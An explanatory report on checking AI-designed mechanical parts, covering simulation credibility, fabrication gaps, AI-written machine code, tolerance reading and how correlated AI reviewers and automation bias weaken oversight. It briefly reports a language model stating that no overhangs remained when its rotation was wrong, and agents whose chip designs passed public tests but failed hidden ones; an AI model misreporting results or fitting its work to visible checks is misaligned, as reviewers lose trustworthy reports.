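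Chip design offers a larger test of the same idea. In *AIChipBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let AI agents debug hardware designs against public tests, then graded the results on hidden ones. 148 designs passed every public test but failed the final grading. When the team retested 69 accepted designs under new conditions, 45 failed, so even a hidden test covers only some of the conditions a design may face. These rates do not carry over to mechanical parts such as brackets, because the chips failed mostly through errors in stored data, and a bracket stores no data.

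If the better simulation is slow, a team can reserve it for the most promising designs. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) compared ways of choosing genetic circuits with a fast simulator and a better reference model. Using only the fast simulator left an average shortfall of 0.305 on the study's scale. Using about a third of the budget to re-score the fast simulator's top designs in the better model cut the shortfall to 0.016, compared with 0.034 for using the better model alone. But Flynn tuned this method on the same data used to test it, so it may do less well elsewhere.

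For the pump bracket, the agent could see the results for a 100 N downward load, while the reviewer could withhold a sideways load, a reversed load and a case with one loose bolt. The written requirement must cover all of these, for example by stating that the pump can be mounted in any direction and that the bracket must hold with one bolt loose. Otherwise the agent fails a test that it had no reason to design for. Once the agent receives a result from a withheld case, the reviewer needs a new case to replace it.

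A second solver is a useful check if someone sets up its analysis from the written requirement instead of copying the first input file. A copied file would repeat any setup mistake, such as a load in the wrong direction.

### How much evidence a simulation needs

A cracked bracket on a test bench costs less than one that drops a pump on someone, so the second case deserves more evidence. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) makes this explicit. It rates the consequence of a wrong decision and how much the decision depends on the simulation, then uses the two ratings to suggest how strictly to follow the standard:

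| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Optional | Case by case | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | Optional | Case by case | Case by case | Full | Full |
| Moderate | Optional | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case | Full |
| Minor | Optional | Optional | Optional | Case by case | Case by case |
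| Negligible | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Case by case |

"Controlling" means that the simulation is the only evidence. If a falling pump could cause a minor injury, the consequence is moderate, and a team relying on FEA alone should follow the whole standard. If the team also has some test results for the real bracket in its actual surroundings, the simulation's influence falls to minor and the standard becomes optional. If a failure could kill someone, whether to apply the standard is still decided case by case, even with ample testing. NASA lets projects adapt the matrix, and a workshop could do the same.

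NASA also rates the evidence on separate factors, including where the input data came from, how uncertain the results are and how much they change when the inputs change. It advises against combining these ratings into one score. In a combined score, a high rating for the solver would obscure the fact that a language model had guessed the 100 N force.

The US medical-device regulator takes a similar approach. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (FDA, 2023) defines credibility as trust in a model's ability to predict, and recommends a risk-based framework. It covers physics-based simulations such as FEA. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, it does not cover standalone machine-learning models. A neural network that predicts stress directly from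 a picture would therefore probably need a different justification. A NASA handbook (2026) gives guidance on applying NASA's own standard to AI models.

### What the ideal part leaves out

Even a credible FEA usually describes an ideal part, with the exact dimensions of the CAD model and uniform material properties. The simulation-to-fabrication gap is the difference between the calculated result and what a particular machine and batch of material produce. Starostina and colleagues, for example, list manufacturing tolerances among the things their stent model leaves out.

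Thickness is the easiest of these to include. If the 5 mm steel plate is made 4.8 mm thick, its stress under the 100 N load rises from 120 to 130 MPa. The engineer can allow for this by running the analysis at the smallest permitted thickness.

**Layer direction.** A 3D-printed part is often weaker between its layers than along them. Suppose a printed plastic withstands 50 MPa along the layers but only 25 MPa across them. A 20 N load on the 4 mm plate causes a stress of 37.5 MPa. The plate holds if printed flat but breaks if printed standing on end, because bending then pulls the layers apart. The CAD geometry is identical in both cases, so the analysis also needs the print direction and the strength in each direction.

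Printed and cast parts can contain small pores. A round pore roughly doubles the stress right beside it. This may matter little in a ductile metal under a steady load, but in a part that supports a vibrating pump, the pore can start a crack that grows over millions of cycles. A material's data sheet usually gives the strength of defect-free test pieces, and the workshop's process may produce more pores than the supplier's did.

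**Residual stress.** Uneven cooling, welding and machining can leave stress in a part before anyone loads it. If the surface of the 5 mm plate already carries 60 MPa of tension in the direction of bending, the 100 N load brings the total to 180 MPa, over the 157 MPa limit. The part can also warp when the operator removes it from the machine.

**Heat.** Plastics lose stiffness and strength when they warm up, like the aircraft's printed elbow. Heat can also create stress without any outside force. If both ends of a steel plate are held rigidly so that it cannot expand, warming it by 50 °C produces about 120 MPa of compression, as much stress as the pump's weight causes in the 5 mm plate. An analysis at room temperature would not include this stress.

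## Making and inspecting the first part

Before a machine can make a part from an approved CAD model, someone has to choose a process, and software has to convert the model into layers or cutter movements and write commands for that particular machine. Each conversion can add an error that was not in the model the engineer checked.

### Choosing a process

The choice of process for the pump bracket also helps settle its material and the shape of its inside corner, both of which the designer left open. A workshop could bend the bracket from 4 mm steel plate, mill it from a solid block or print it in plastic. Bending always leaves a rounded inside corner. Milling can leave an almost sharp one, but it turns about 85% of the block into chips. Printing can produce a sharp or a rounded corner, but many desktop printers are only accurate to a few tenths of a millimetre, and the designer allows ±0.1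 mm on the hole spacing. The workshop could print the bracket without holes and drill them afterwards.

### Checking that the process can make the shape

A manufacturability check looks for features that the chosen process cannot produce. For example, a milling cutter is round, so it cannot cut a pocket with sharp internal corners.

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles* (Deylami, Izadipour and Alaeddini, 2026) describes a small neural network trained to check whether a part can be made, taking tolerances into account. Its input is a table of dimensions and their permitted deviations, not a CAD file. A script generated 100,000 designs for each of three cases: a block with a drilled hole, a block with a milled pocket, and a block with both. It labelled each design as makeable or not, using design rules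 and the sizes of commercially available tools. Half of the designs were close to a limit, where a small change in a tolerance can change the label.

The network wrongly passed 3% of the unmakeable designs with a hole and 4% of those with a pocket. With both features, it passed 14%, and about 13% of the designs it approved could not be made. The test designs were deliberately hard, so the error rate on ordinary parts may be lower. The labels came from a script, so the test measures how well the network agrees with that script, and a workshop that has the script can run it instead of the network.

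The network is more useful for showing which dimension causes a problem. Deylami and colleagues used it to correct a bad design in four steps:

| Change | Score (0.5 or more passes) | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | Sharp corners in the pocket |
| 2.5 mm corner radius | 0.022 | A cutter that small cannot reach the bottom |
| 5 mm corner radius | 0.132 | A wall only 1 mm thick |
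| Pocket moved, leaving a 7 mm wall | 0.130 | A 5 mm hole 30 mm deep |
| Hole depth reduced to 20 mm | 0.769 | None found |

The team first machined the version with the 1 mm wall, which came out badly distorted. They then machined the final version, which they describe as free of defects. They give no measured dimensions for either. The score fell slightly when they corrected the thin wall, so it is a poor measure of progress.

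"Not manufacturable" can have several meanings. Deylami and colleagues acknowledge that a workshop could drill the deep hole, but its depth is six times its diameter, which breaks their guideline. The benchmark from Singh and colleagues allows up to eight times, so the hole would pass. A checker should report whether a feature is impossible, risky or merely against a guideline.

For 3D printing, the usual problem is an overhang, a downward-facing surface with nothing underneath to support it. George, Keefe and colleagues (2026), in *AgentsCAD*, describe a system that finds overhangs and changes the part to remove them:

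1. A geometry program reads the STEP file and flags overhangs using a fixed rule.
2. A neural network trained on 59,665 parts labels faces as pockets, slots, chamfers and so on. In tests it labelled 85% of faces correctly.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommends how to turn or modify the part, with tools that calculate the effect of each rotation.
4. Ordinary CAD code makes the changes, and GPT-4o inspects pictures of the result.

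In the main example, a birdhouse, two round holes had overhangs. Laying the part on its side fixed one of them. The system changed the other to a teardrop, which a printer can build without support because its top is pointed. A second check found no overhangs, but GPT-4o could not confirm the wall thickness from the pictures. The calculation tools were essential because, without them, the language model proposed turning a face by +45° when the correct angle was −30°, and still stated that no overhangs remained. George and colleagues report no measurements of a printed birdhouse.

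A teardrop-shaped hole is fine in a birdhouse, but it could leave a locating pin loose in the pump bracket. Changing the part's orientation for printing changes the direction of its layers, which affects its strength. The corrected file is therefore a new design and has to go through the geometry and strength checks again.

### Keeping tolerances attached to the part

A STEP file can carry tolerances, but many workshops still take them from a 2D drawing supplied with the CAD model. To use these tolerances, software has to read each one and attach it to the right feature.

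In *From Drawings to Decisions*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a system on 1,367 mechanical drawings to read their annotations. One model finds each annotation, even if rotated, and cuts it out. A second model turns the cut-out into structured text. The better of the two models they tried for this second step recovered 99.2% of the information, but 11.5% of its output was wrong or invented. An invented tolerance may be harder for an inspector to notice than a missing one because it leaves no visible gap.

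The same group later worked on attaching the tolerances to features of the 3D model. A "10" on a drawing could be a hole diameter, a slot width, a radius or a depth. *Context-Aware Mapping of 2D Drawing Annotations to 3D CAD Features* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each possible match, weighting the type of feature at 40%, size at 40% and context at 20%, with some adjustments. When several matches score about the same, GPT-4o chooses between them. A person then reviews the result.

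On 20 real parts, before that review, 84% of the links the system made were correct, and it found 90% of the links it should have. It also lists any annotation it could not place and records how it made each link, which gives the reviewer a starting point. Only one of the 101 mappings involved a geometric tolerance, such as flatness or position, so the results provide almost no evidence of how well the system handles those tolerances.

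The second test assumed that the annotations had already been read. If a workshop ran the two systems in sequence and their errors were independent, about a quarter of the tolerances would be wrong or on the wrong feature before anyone reviewed them. This estimate is rough because the tests used different drawings. The matching also counts any size within 0.1 mm as a full match, so on a part with holes of 10.00 mm and 10.08 mm, the software could not determine from size alone which hole a "10" belongs to.

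### Errors added by each conversion

| Conversion | Error it can add | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| CAD model to STEP file | Lost tolerances | Reload the file and look for them |
| CAD model to mesh | Flattened curves; lost units, tolerances and material | Measure a known length and a hole |
| Mesh to printer layers | Rounded thicknesses; missing thin walls | Look through the layer preview |
| CAD model to cutter path | Wrong cutter, side or depth | Simulate the cut and compare it with the model |
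| Cutter path to machine code | Wrong units, or commands meant for another machine | Simulate the final code |
| Machine code to machine | Wrong starting point, tool length or clamp position | Watch a slow first run |

An STL mesh contains coordinates without a unit. If the software exports the bracket in inches and the printer's software reads the numbers as millimetres, the holes end up 1.6 mm apart instead of 40 mm. That error is easy to see on screen, but the same mistake in machining can be dangerous. Most machine tools follow G-code, a list of text commands in which G20 selects inches and G21 selects millimetres. If a program includes neither, the machine may use whichever unit the previous job used. If that was inches, a drilling depth of 4 mm becomes 4 inches, and the drill goes through the bracket and into the table.

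Smaller errors are harder to see. For example, the pump's mounting plate might need a 10.00 ± 0.05 mm hole for a locating pin. If the mesh represents the hole with 24 flat strips, the opening measures only 9.91 mm between opposite strips, so it is out of tolerance before printing starts. The mesh doesn't record the tolerance, so the error can't be found by checking the mesh alone.

Slicing also rounds a part's thickness to a whole number of layers. With 0.3 mm layers, a printer makes a 4 mm plate either 3.9 mm thick (13 layers) or 4.2 mm thick (14 layers).

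Some automated checkers convert the part into small cubes, called voxels. Deylami and colleagues found that representing a hole's size and shape accurately takes at least 16 cubes across its diameter. With 16 cubes across each of the bracket's 6 mm holes, each cube would be 0.375 mm wide, nearly four times the ±0.1 mm tolerance on the spacing between the holes.

### Machine code written by AI

AI systems can also write the G-code. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier tests in which GPT-4 could handle only simple operations such as drilling. *MillBill* (2026) reports much better results from November 2026. The researchers gave several AI systems 100 parts to mill, 90 of which had to be cut from more than one side. They simulated each program and measured how much of the part's surface was within 0.1 mm of the design.

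| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface cut too deep |
|---|---|---|
| MillBill | 97.4% | 0.5% |
| MillBill without its language model | 97.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.9% | 39.0% |

MillBill uses Qwen3.8-27B too, but only to choose operations, tools and cutting speeds. Ordinary algorithms calculate the cutter's path, simulate the cut and report any errors to the model. When Qwen had to do the geometry itself, it did worse than leaving the blocks uncut, which would have scored about 11%. Removing the language model lowers MillBill's score by less than half a percentage point, so most of its performance comes from the algorithms.

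The comparison with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is less clear. Those models had a budget of $2 per part and no feedback on their programs. MillBill had up to three attempts, guided by the same simulator that produced the final score. Its first attempts averaged 95.6%, close to Astra's result. With a stricter limit of 0.05 mm, Astra was slightly ahead, 90.2% to 89.3%.

An average above 90% can also include a ruined part; Astra scored 1.1% on one. Astra and Opus made most of their mistakes in turning the part to cut it from the side and in allowing for the size of the tool. Some programs also added a pass to remove rough edges, but it cut into the part. Another pass can remove leftover material, but it cannot repair a part that has been cut into.

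A model can get a perfect score even if its locating hole is the wrong size. The hole's wall can be 0.1 mm out all the way round without lowering the score, so the diameter could be anything from 9.80 to 10.20 mm, while the drawing allows only 9.95 to 10.05 mm. Small features also have little effect on the score. The walls of the bracket's two holes make up about 1.2% of its surface, so a program could put both holes in the wrong place and still score above 98%.

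The plan that comes with the code needs checking too. For one part, MillBill's plan included milling the rounded edges. The software could not convert that step into a cutter path and skipped it, but the part still scored 99.92%.

### Simulating the machine and watching the first run

A cutting simulation may not model the machine. MillBill's omits the clamps, the machine's travel limits, and tool bending and wear, and it does not verify threads. Six of the 100 parts were too long for a typical machine of this kind, yet MillBill's programs for them scored 98.8%.

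A new clamp or a different size of block can also make valid code cause a collision, as Lee (2026) points out in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*. He proposes dividing the space inside the machine into small cells and proving that the tool and the clamps never occupy the same one. If the proof fails, the language model receives the location of the collision and rewrites that part of the path. The proof applies only to the clamps as placed in the computer model, so an operator who moves a clamp by 20 mm needs a new proof.

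*Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) recommends checking the code together with the machine's display, because the code alone does not show the machine's state. Before the first cut, an operator should check that the units, the starting point, and each tool's number and length on the display match the set-up sheet.

The operator then runs the program with the tool raised well clear of the part. For the first real cut, they step through the program one command at a time, at reduced speed, with a hand near the stop button. Pausing to measure the first hole gives the operator a chance to correct the rest. With a printer, the operator should watch the first few layers and come back when the print reaches its first overhang.

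### Measuring the first part

First-article inspection is a full measurement of the first part from a production process. The inspector numbers every requirement on the drawing, a step called ballooning, and records the measured value and the instrument used beside each number. The requirements on the inspection sheet should come from the approved drawing, because if an AI system misread a tolerance and also wrote the sheet, the part could pass against the wrong limit.

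The instrument has to be much more accurate than the tolerance, and a common rule is ten times. An ordinary digital caliper, accurate to about 0.02 or 0.03 mm, is too coarse for a hole of 10.00 ± 0.05 mm, so the inspector needs a bore gauge or a coordinate measuring machine. Temperature also changes a part's dimensions, especially in plastics. In a bracket printed in ABS, a common plastic, the holes are about 0.07 mm further apart when the part is 20 °C above room temperature, which is most of the ±0.1 mm allowed.

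A good first part shows that the process can make good parts, but not how often it will. Suppose the first locating hole measures 10.02 mm and passes. The workshop then makes thousands more, with an average diameter of 10.02 mm and a standard deviation of 0.015 mm. The upper limit of 10.05 mm is two standard deviations above the average, so if the diameters are normally distributed, about 2.3% of the holes are too large and almost none are too small.

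The process capability index, Cpk, expresses this as a single number:

Cpk = min(U − μ, μ − L) / 3σ

U and L are the upper and lower limits, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. The nearer limit is 0.03 mm from the average, and three standard deviations are 0.045 mm, so Cpk is 0.03 / 0.045 = 0.67. At a Cpk of 1, the nearer limit is three standard deviations from the average. Many customers ask for a Cpk of at least 1.33, which means the nearer limit is at least four standard deviations away.

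Moving the average to 10.00 mm would raise Cpk to 1.11 and cut the failures from 23 holes in 1,000 to about one. To reach 1.33, the workshop would also have to reduce the standard deviation to about 0.0125 mm, perhaps by using a stiffer tool or reaming the holes after drilling.

As with growth runs, measuring reveals such a problem sooner than counting passes and failures. Thirty holes in a row would have about a 50% chance of all passing. But if measurements of those holes gave a Cpk of 0.67, the true value would probably be between about 0.46 and 0.88, well below 1.33. The calculation assumes a stable process, so the workshop has to keep sampling as the drill wears.

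### AI-designed parts that people have made and measured

Some of the best-measured examples of AI-designed parts come from dentistry. Alfaifi's *A Systematic Review of the Accuracy of Crowns Designed Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 12 studies of 1,630 crowns designed by AI, with ordinary CAD or by traditional methods. The AI-designed crowns fitted as well as or better than those designed with ordinary CAD. Alfaifi rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Ten of the studies tested crowns in the laboratory rather than in patients. The studies also measured fit in different ways, from X-ray scans to silicone moulds of the gap.

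A typical experiment, *Evaluation of the accuracy, occlusal contact and clinical applications of zirconia crowns*, compared ten crowns designed by AI with ten designed by a technician. The researchers made all 20 for the same model tooth and from the same material.

According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Computer-Aided Design (CAD)*, a study by Nagata and colleagues found an average misfit on the biting surface of 26 micrometres for AI-designed crowns and 276 for those designed with conventional CAD. Alfaifi reports that the same study found no significant difference at the crown's edge, where a gap can let in decay. Crowns are also a favourable case for AI, because they all have similar shapes and a scan of the mouth supplies the surfaces they must fit, while a designer's sketch of a bracket supplies much less information.

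In *RocketSmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) had an agent design four large hobby rockets. The agent used ordinary software to predict the flights and slice the parts for printing. The team printed the parts and inspected them by hand before launch. All four rockets flew stably, and two came back fit to fly again. Altimeter readings from some of the flights showed that the rockets reached about 80% of the predicted height.

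A stable flight is a good test of the whole design, but it does not show whether each part met its dimensions. The shortfall in height is a measured gap between simulation and fabrication. Pak and colleagues note that printed parts often differ slightly from their planned weights and sizes. Entering the measured values in the flight software before launch can remove some of the error.

### Testing the material in service conditions

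The plastic air inlet elbow that softened on the Cozy Mk IV aircraft in March 2025 was part of a modified fuel system that had already been flight-tested. The full accident report from the AAIB (2026) states that the Light Aircraft Association, unaware of the elbow, approved the system in 2022 after those tests. The system had run for 37 hours when the elbow collapsed.

Those 37 hours may not have included the worst conditions. On the final approach the pilot extended an airbrake under the aircraft. The AAIB thinks this may have drawn air across the hot exhaust pipes and down over the elbow, which the engine was already heating. A test on the ground, or in flight with the airbrake closed, might not have reproduced this flow of hot air.

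The elbow softened at about half the temperature the owner expected. He understood from the seller that it was carbon-fibre-filled ABS, but the investigators never established exactly what the material was. The Light Aircraft Association planned to send all its inspectors an alert about 3D-printed parts and to mention the alert in the data sheets they use when renewing an aircraft's permit.

A workshop can test the plastic itself rather than rely on the reel's label. The AAIB used differential scanning calorimetry, which heats a small sample and detects the temperature at which the plastic softens. The sample should come from the same reel as the part, ideally from a test piece printed alongside it. This test would have revealed the elbow's material before the first flight.

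A plastic can slowly stretch under load well below its softening temperature, so checking that temperature is not enough. The workshop should first measure how hot the pump bracket gets with the pump running at full power in its closed housing. It can then hang the pump's weight from a printed bracket in an oven slightly hotter than that, and measure the sag after an hour, a day and a week. A vibration test at the same temperature would cover the other main load. None of the AI tools described here replaces these tests. *MUSE* (2026) warns that a good score on its benchmark does not establish that the material is suitable or that the part can carry a load.

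### Proving that the machine used the approved file

By the time the first bracket passes inspection, its design may exist as a CAD program, a STEP file, a mesh, a drawing and several versions of G-code. If these files are all named "bracket_final", nobody can tell from the inspection result which ones are good.

Version control is software that keeps every saved version of a file, with the date, the person who changed it and the reason. It works especially well when an AI model has written the part as a program, because a reviewer can see, for example, that a value on one line changed from 40 to 42. With most ordinary CAD files, the software shows only that the file changed.

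A file hash is a short code, calculated from the whole file, that identifies one exact version. The common SHA-256 method gives 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different code, and the chance of an accidental match is too small to matter. The workshop records the hash at approval and calculates it again from the file on the machine. If the two match, the machine has the approved file. As with a chip factory's stored recipes, they will also match if the file already contained an error when it was approved.

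Hashes need some care with CAD files. Most CAD programs write the time of export into a STEP file, so exporting an unchanged bracket twice gives two different hashes. The workshop should therefore store the approved file and make the part from that copy instead of exporting it again. The hash of the STEP file also does not cover the G-code made from it. The record for the bracket should include:

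- the hashes of the CAD model, the drawing and the final machine code;
- the name, version and settings of the program that made the code;
- the machine, tools and clamps;
- the material and its batch number;
- the inspection report for the first part.

The list has to be stored where people who edit the files cannot change it. Otherwise someone could replace both the file and its hash.

Some settings exist only on the machine. Suppose a milling cutter makes the locating hole by moving in a circle. To reduce the hole's average diameter from 10.02 mm to 10.00 mm, the operator can change the cutter size stored in the machine by a few hundredths of a millimetre. This correction does not change the file or its hash, so the operator has to record it separately.

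## Choosing reviewers: software, a second model or a person

The reviewer of a growth recipe or CAD model can be ordinary software, a second AI model or a person who knows the process. Adding another reviewer helps only if the new one finds faults that the others miss.

### What each reviewer can find

Software measures what someone has specified. An AI model that accepts pictures can assess the overall shape and detect a missing feature. A person with process knowledge can ask whether the request itself makes sense. The table shows how each would probably handle five faults from the bracket and the growth recipes.

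| Fault | Software | Second AI model | Person with process knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holes 42 mm apart instead of 40 | Finds it by measuring | Misses it in a picture | Misses it without measuring |
| One hole missing | Finds it if someone wrote a test | Finds it if a picture shows that face | Finds it |
| The 40 meant the gap between the hole edges | Misses it | May ask, if told to question the request | Finds it by checking the pump's drawing |
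| 5% hydrogen in argon | Finds it if the limit is in the program | May find it | Finds it |
| Outdated carbon deposition rate | Misses it, unless it checks the date | Misses it | May suspect it, knowing the machine |

A model can question a specification too, as Yuan and colleagues showed with ProCAD.

Someone also has to write the software's tests. In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write them from descriptions of 200 parts. A typical test checks that the part is one solid or that a hole goes right through. The team then planted faults in correct parts. After four rounds of improvement, the tests caught 79% of new planted faults when the description was detailed and 73% when it was brief. The true rates may be lower because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also generated the new faults, so the tests and the trial could both omit the same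 kinds of fault.

Even so, the tests agreed with people better than other automatic scores did. Five researchers with CAD experience opened 125 generated parts and decided whether each met its description. When a part that the majority accepted was compared with one that it rejected, the tests scored the accepted part higher about 85% of the time, against 68% for an AI judge looking at pictures and 67% for Chamfer distance. The five people agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so one person's verdict is not a perfect standard either.

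### Combining measurements with pictures

Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani (2026), in *CADSmith*, built a system that uses both software and an AI judge:

1. Claude Sonnet turns a written request into a plan with dimensions, then into a CadQuery program.
2. Software runs the program. If it crashes, the model gets up to three chances to repair it.
3. Geometry software measures the part's volume, outside dimensions and centre of mass, counts its faces, edges and corners, and rejects any invalid solid.
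4. Claude Opus, a stronger model, compares the request with the program, the measurements and three pictures of the part.
5. If Claude Opus rejects the part, the system revises it, up to five times.

The researchers tested it on 100 parts: 50 simple shapes, 25 engineering parts and 25 complex ones.

| Version | Programs that ran | Median Chamfer distance | Mean Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
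| One answer from Claude Sonnet, no checks | 95% | 0.55 | 28.37 |
| Full system, but the judge gets no pictures | 99% | 0.48 | 18.19 |
| Full system | 100% | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The mean fell by 97% but the median by only 13%, because the typical part was already close and most of the improvement came from preventing a few very large errors. CADSmith squares each gap before averaging, so one part with its surface 50 mm out of place would score about 2,500 and could alone account for most of the 28.37 mean.

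The pictures seem to matter most for complex parts, where removing them raised the mean from 1.42 to 49.68. They also seem to matter for the simpler parts, although Barkley and colleagues conclude that measurements alone are enough for those. The overall mean without pictures was 18.19, so the simpler parts must have averaged about 8, compared with 0.5 with pictures.

The fall from 28.37 cannot be attributed to the judge alone, because the full system also adds planning, reference documents and repairs. The judge accepted 88 of the 100 parts without revision. The paper reports no repeat runs, so chance variation in a few bad parts may explain some of the difference.

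Both kinds of check missed small gaps between the arms and hub of a quadcopter frame. The gaps were hard to see in the three pictures. The frame scored 0.985 for IoU, and Claude Opus passed it on the first attempt. If the gaps cut the arms off completely, a program that counted separate solids would have found the fault. In an example from Mallis and colleagues, such a test caught two pieces of a part that had failed to join.

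### When software and a model disagree

de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà (2026), in *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation*, compared two ways of criticising a design. Their system, LLMForge, gave seven AI models 97 design problems covering plates, boxes, cylinders and L-brackets. In one version, software scored pictures of each part for visible holes, distance from the edges and similar features. The other version added a critic, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which compared three pictures with the request.

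With software criticism, the four best models produced their highest-scoring design at the first revision in 62–83% of problems. With the AI critic, two of these models produced their best design at the second revision in just over half of the problems and at the third in another 31–38%. Written criticism may help models keep improving for longer, but the scores with the AI critic included the critic's own opinion.

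Cylinders were the hardest shape, scoring 0.04–0.07 points lower overall than plates and L-brackets. The software's visual score and the AI critic's score also diverged by up to 0.15 points relative to those shapes. The researchers suggest that cylinders have fewer holes for the software to check, and that the critic may have seen few industrial cylinders in training.

The software's scoring rule probably contributes too. It measures how much of a rectangular box the part fills when seen from above. A rectangular plate fills the whole box, but a perfect cylinder fills only π/4 of it, or 79%. At the weight LLMForge uses, this lowers a correct cylinder's visual score by 0.06 points. So when two reviewers disagree, someone has to check the scoring rule as well as the part.

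The critic could also score designs too highly. It gave INTELLECT's designs the second-highest average score of the seven models, although only 29% of INTELLECT's attempts produced a usable mesh. The software builds each L-bracket by putting two boxes in the same file without fusing them, and a test for a watertight surface misses this because both boxes are closed.

### Reviewing a drawing

*MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models with 20,778 questions about 3,281 two-dimensional mechanical drawings. Two of the ten question types resemble a reviewer's work: finding anomalies, and judging whether a drawing is consistent and follows the standards. For some of these questions, experts had removed a necessary dimension from the drawing or inserted a wrong size or symbol.

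| Model | Finding anomalies | Judging consistency |
|---|---|---|
| MechVL, trained on these kinds of question | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, the model MechVL started from | 62.9% | 49.3% |

Training helped a small model outperform much larger ones at finding anomalies. It trailed Gemini on consistency, probably by only three questions, since the percentages fit a 75-question test. The general models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. A wrong answer could be either a missed fault or a false alarm, so these figures are not detection rates.

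The answer key for many of the questions came from a majority vote among strong AI models. If those models share a mistake, the benchmark marks it as correct.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If they fail on the same cases, both miss 10%, and the extra reviewer has added nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

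P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses.

One study tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving one reviewer's miss rate to 5% would reduce that share more, to 2.9%.

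Mixing model families had little measured benefit. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse, accepting 8.9% instead of 8.4%. A workshop should therefore choose a second model mainly for its accuracy on known faults.

Adding models gives diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. By the formula given earlier for correlated growth runs, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of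 the time.

A panel of AI judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any single configuration. Adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt.

These experiments used text, so their correlations may not apply to brackets, but the general pattern has appeared in several settings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models share more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as capability rose. Better models miss fewer errors, but another good model is more likely to miss the same ones.

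### Making the reviewers differ

**Inputs.** Two reviewers who see the same pictures can't find a fault that the pictures don't show. In *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026), an AI judge and three engineering students ranked CAD systems in much the same order, but they all saw the same eight views. For the bracket, one reviewer could receive the exported STEP file and another the drawing. Neither should start with the designing model's explanation, which may make a mistake sound reasonable.

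Engineers often project a finished model back into a 2D drawing and compare it with the original. *DrawScore* (2026) automates this comparison. Even a narrow slot appears as complete lines in a drawing, so a mistake in it is easy to see. Similarly, a hand calculation can provide a second check on a strength analysis, and testing a design on a load case withheld during the design process can reveal that it was fitted to its simulator.

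**Models.** Asking a model to check its own work is the weakest arrangement. GPT-6 Astra corrected many of its own CAD errors but missed a loose gear, and Zou and colleagues conclude that professional verification is still necessary. Even a different type of model may not help enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model. One possible reason is that both read instructions too literally. If "40" has an unstated meaning in a workshop, several models could misread it the same way.

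A reviewer who has to meet the designer's deadline has a reason to overlook faults. Someone outside the project should choose the reviewer and occasionally plant a known fault in the design, such as a hole that stops 1 mm short. The share of planted faults each reviewer misses is a local estimate of their miss rate, and comparing those misses shows how often reviewers miss the same faults.

A workshop can also look for contradictions by asking each model separately whether "the lower hole goes right through" and "the lower hole stops inside the plate" are true. If a model answers yes to both, one of those answers must be wrong, even if nobody has measured the hole. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors shared by two models' written answers. It can't find the rest because those wrong answers were consistent.

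### How people review a machine's work

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can make a person's errors depend on the machine's, even though the two work in different ways.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) shows the effect in a task close to engineering inspection. Participants searched pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after seeing a robot's check. There were 42 participants, all students, according to The Psychologist. Of the five defects used for the comparison, those working alone found 4.2 on average and missed 16%, while those working with the robot found 3.3 and missed 34%.

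If the robot misses 10% of defects, a person who stays as attentive as when working alone would reduce that to 1.6%, but at the higher miss rate 3.4% would get through. The two together still miss fewer defects than either would alone, though the improvement is smaller than their separate miss rates suggest. Cymek told Robohub that the test needs repeating with skilled workers in real workplaces.

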